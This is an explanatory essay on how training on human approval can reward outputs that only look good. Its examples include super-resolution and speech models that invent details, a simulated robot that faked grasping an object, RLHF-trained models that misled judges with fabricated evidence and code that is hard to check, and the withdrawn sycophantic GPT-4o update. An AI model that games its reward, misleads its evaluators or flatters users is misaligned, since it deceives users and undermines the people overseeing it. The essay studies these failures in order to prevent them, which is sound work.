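Judges who see a small photograph and two enlargements made from it can't tell which enlargement is closer to the full-size original, except through general knowledge of what faces or scans look like. A reconstruction loss compares the model's output with the original during training, so it penalises the model for inventing details that usually turn out to be wrong.

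Song, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried an intermediate solution in *RefReward-SR* by showing annotators the small photograph. They degraded 5,130 sharp photographs and enlarged the results with eight models. At least three annotators ranked each group of four candidates, which sometimes included the original, by how well they matched the small photograph and how natural the objects looked. The researchers removed unreliable groups and used the remaining 4,699 to fine-tune a vision-language model that scores an enlargement against its small input.

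The table shows how often, in percent, different evaluators agreed with people on enlargements of 200 photographs. In the second test, two of every four candidates came from enlargement models not represented in the training data.

| Evaluator | Compares the enlargement with | Familiar models | Some new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefReward-SR | The small photograph | 85.0 | 80.2 |
| Another annotator | The small photograph | 84.7 | 81.8 |
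| LPIPS | The original | 62.5 | 58.8 |
| MUSIQ | Nothing | 60.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The small photograph | 58.8 | 47.9 |
| PSNR | The original | 41.8 | 35.5 |

RefReward-SR matched human judgments about as well as people matched each other's. The general-purpose model Gemini did much worse, partly because such models often gave similar enlargements identical scores, which the agreement measure penalises. PSNR disagreed with human judgments more often than it agreed.

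When raters agree on an enlarged photograph, they agree about how it looks and how well it fits the small one. The *PULSE* experiments showed that a sharp face can shrink to exactly the right blurred pixels and still belong to someone else. Comparing an enlargement with its input reveals contradictions, such as a window where the input clearly has a wall, but not invented details that fit the input.

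Song and colleagues' training experiment shows how much the original adds. They fine-tuned the larger of the two DP2O-SR base models with GRPO on the sum of three rewards: RefReward-SR, closeness to the original as measured by LPIPS, and an automatic quality score that doesn't use the original. They then repeated the training, leaving out one reward each time. The table gives results for 100 real photographs.

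| Version | LPIPS (lower is closer to the original) | MUSIQ (higher is better) | Q-Align (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.338 | 68.70 | 3.49 |
| All three rewards | 0.320 | 71.70 | 4.16 |
| Without the LPIPS reward | 0.403 | 74.55 | 4.35 |

Without the LPIPS reward, the model scored best of any version on all six quality measures that ignore the original, but its images were further from the original than before training. This happened even though the reward still included RefReward-SR, which checks images against the small photograph. Distance from the original was measured with LPIPS, so removing the LPIPS reward was expected to increase it somewhat, but that doesn't explain why the result was worse than before training.

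Fifteen volunteers compared five methods on 20 photographs. The version trained on all three rewards won 72.7% of its comparisons, against 67.1% for the DP2O-SR version and 60.2% for the model before either kind of preference training. The volunteers saw the small photograph but not the original, so their votes don't measure how much the models invented.

Song and colleagues point out that originals can be blurry or noisy, which is a reason to combine a reference loss with preferences. But the experiment suggests that dropping the reference loss is risky when accuracy matters.

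### Invented words in speech

Speech enhancement can raise a recording's predicted sound quality while making its words harder for a speech recognition program to identify. In *AuraSE*, Shen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran such a program on 824 noisy recordings with echo, before and after several enhancement systems had cleaned them up. The word error rate was 10.8% for the untreated recordings. A diffusion system called StoRM raised predicted quality from 1.82 to 2.76, but the error rate rose to 27.6%. Another diffusion system, SGMSE, raised quality to 2.62 and the error rate to 22.2%. The recogniser makes mistakes of its own, and people might understand some words that it misses.

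The comparison supports the third premise, since sound quality and content moved in opposite directions, but it doesn't show the effect of preference training. To study that, Shen and colleagues trained their own system, AuraSE, on pairs of its outputs. They picked the winners using automatic metrics, with 40% of the weight on sound quality and 60% on word errors, similarity of meaning and similarity of voice.

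On a test set of 300 recordings, training with either DPO or GRPO improved the sound but made the words less accurate. The error rate rose from 8.8% to between 9.4% and 11.2%. Most of the reward was for faithfulness, but the reward was a weighted sum, so better sound could offset lost words.

A third method improved both measures, raising predicted quality from 3.20 to 3.37 and cutting word errors to 7.6%. It generated eight versions of each recording with different sampling settings, trained on pairs of them, and regularly replaced them with versions from the updated model. The choice of candidates therefore matters as well as the reward. If every clean-sounding candidate has garbled words, the model can't learn from ranking them to produce clean sound and correct words together.

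Shen and colleagues also tried using the true clean recordings as winners. This lowered quality to 3.11 and raised word errors to 13.4%, consistent with the earlier experiments, where real recordings made poor winners. Their better method used the clean recordings and their transcripts only to measure the model's own outputs.

Fifteen experienced listeners rated AuraSE and three other systems on real recordings, with the noisy version available for comparison. They had instructions to lower the score if a system changed the words or the voice. AuraSE scored 3.60 out of 5 before preference training and 3.74 after, each with a margin of error of 0.13, so the improvement is uncertain. Listeners may also miss changed words where the noisy recording is hard to understand.

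### Approval for wrong answers

An early example of approval without success comes from Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots on people's choices between short clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that it instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Judges had a single flat view and couldn't tell how far away the hand was. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happened.

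In text, confident wording can mislead raters, as a camera angle can in video. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers rate chatbot responses from 1 to 5 and another mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

They then gave five language models hidden instructions to respond in a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one. The researchers checked 300 responses themselves and compared their findings with the workers'. The table gives the share of responses marked as containing factual errors, excluding refusals.

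| Style | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers marked the most errors in the cautious responses and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style and knew what they were testing, so they can't be sure that assertive responses contain more errors. But the 22-point gap for assertive responses is too large for sampling error to explain.

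Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall rating, so training on such ratings could make a model more assertive without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with equally high ratings, but it differed from them in many other ways.

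Flawed answers can also win approval by telling users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues as evidence of this. In that study, a model trained to be helpful also became more sycophantic. But when Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model could mislead people, they had explicitly told it to do so.

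Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training has this effect without any such instruction. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on their own test cases.

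The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to 38,716 general preference pairs from Arena's chatbot comparisons and the other to people's verdicts on answers to reading questions. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest test cases, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. People judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether each one came from the model before or after training.

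| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | After | Verdicts that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The figures for approved wrong outputs cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong. In the second row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance.

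The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and readers noticed. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the students' own tests. One such program passed every test a student wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, and the student spotted its error.

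The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval than the reading results. The reward there was a crude imitation of a hurried judge, and a developer could easily have added harder tests. The Arena reward is more realistic because developers do train on such votes. The models were also small by current standards. A stronger model might make fewer errors, but it might also argue more persuasively for the errors that remain. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

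### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects. Thumbs ratings also differ from pairwise choices, though both measure immediate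 approval.

Before the release, most automatic evaluations were positive, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures for such trials include side-by-side preferences. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and no automatic test measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

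Users judging a reply can tell at once whether it is pleasant, but not whether following its advice will turn out well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Someone could object that users liked the update and that OpenAI should not have overruled them. Wen and colleagues could use an answer key to show that people in their experiment approved of errors, but there is no answer key for a chatbot's manner. Calling approval the wrong target therefore requires another standard, such as what the same users would say a month later. A follow-up survey would test the claim directly, but OpenAI reports none for this update.

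### Helping people judge better

More skilled judges find more errors. Hosking and colleagues marked factual errors in ordinary responses almost five times as often as the online workers did. But Wen and colleagues' experienced programmers still approved nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was off but couldn't say what, and such doubts are easy to overrule when the metrics look good.

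Giving judges more time should help when the evidence is in the text. In the reading task, judges had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly fifteen minutes to read. The questions weren't beyond human ability, since groups of three to five people without a time limit had produced the answer key. However, the second reward model for this task was also trained on verdicts from people without a time limit. After the language model was trained with it, the share of wrong answers that judges approved rose 24 points, about as much as after training on Arena votes. This doesn't prove that more time is useless in training, because the reward model may have missed what made those verdicts careful, and the final judges still had only three minutes.

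Access to sources helps only if people use them. Hosking and colleagues told the workers who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still missed most of the errors the researchers found. They earned £0.60 for checking two responses, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on a typical pair. Making the missing information visible can work better than asking people to look for it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the grasping robot's scene so that judges could estimate depth, and says this solved the problem.

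A checklist of errors can get people to count the errors they notice, but it won't necessarily help them notice errors. Workers who had gone through the list gave overall ratings that tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the ratings of people who hadn't. But the same workers had trouble judging the items separately. When Hosking and colleagues paired a response with the wrong question, workers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, although its facts hadn't changed.

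Language models can also help people check answers by writing critiques, debating each other in front of a judge or suggesting test cases. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such methods haven't tested them on errors that mislead people. They tried a detector, a small network that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether its output is wrong. Earlier researchers had used a similar detector on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when its prompt contained a trigger. It rated flawed programs as more likely to be wrong than sound ones 99.3% of the time. On Wen and colleagues' models, the detector did little better than guessing. A tool that catches errors a model was deliberately trained to make may therefore miss errors that arise in ordinary training.

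The best-supported remedy is to reward correctness directly wherever a test for it exists. Wen and colleagues repeated the training, basing the reward on the answer key for reading and on the benchmark's full set of tests, 34 per problem on average, for programming. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than before. This check used 160 of the 250 questions. In programming, broader test coverage probably explains much of the difference, since the earlier reward, which had led to misleading programs, also used objective tests, but only two easy ones.

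Even a complete test of the final answer doesn't check the rest of the response. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, so training on that score doesn't favor the proof. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model trained on the answer key chose better answers, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and often left readers unsure. A developer who wants good explanations still has to ask people to judge them, preferably people who also have the answer key. There is no answer key for how an imaginary lighthouse should look, and in that case people's approval is much closer to being the goal itself.
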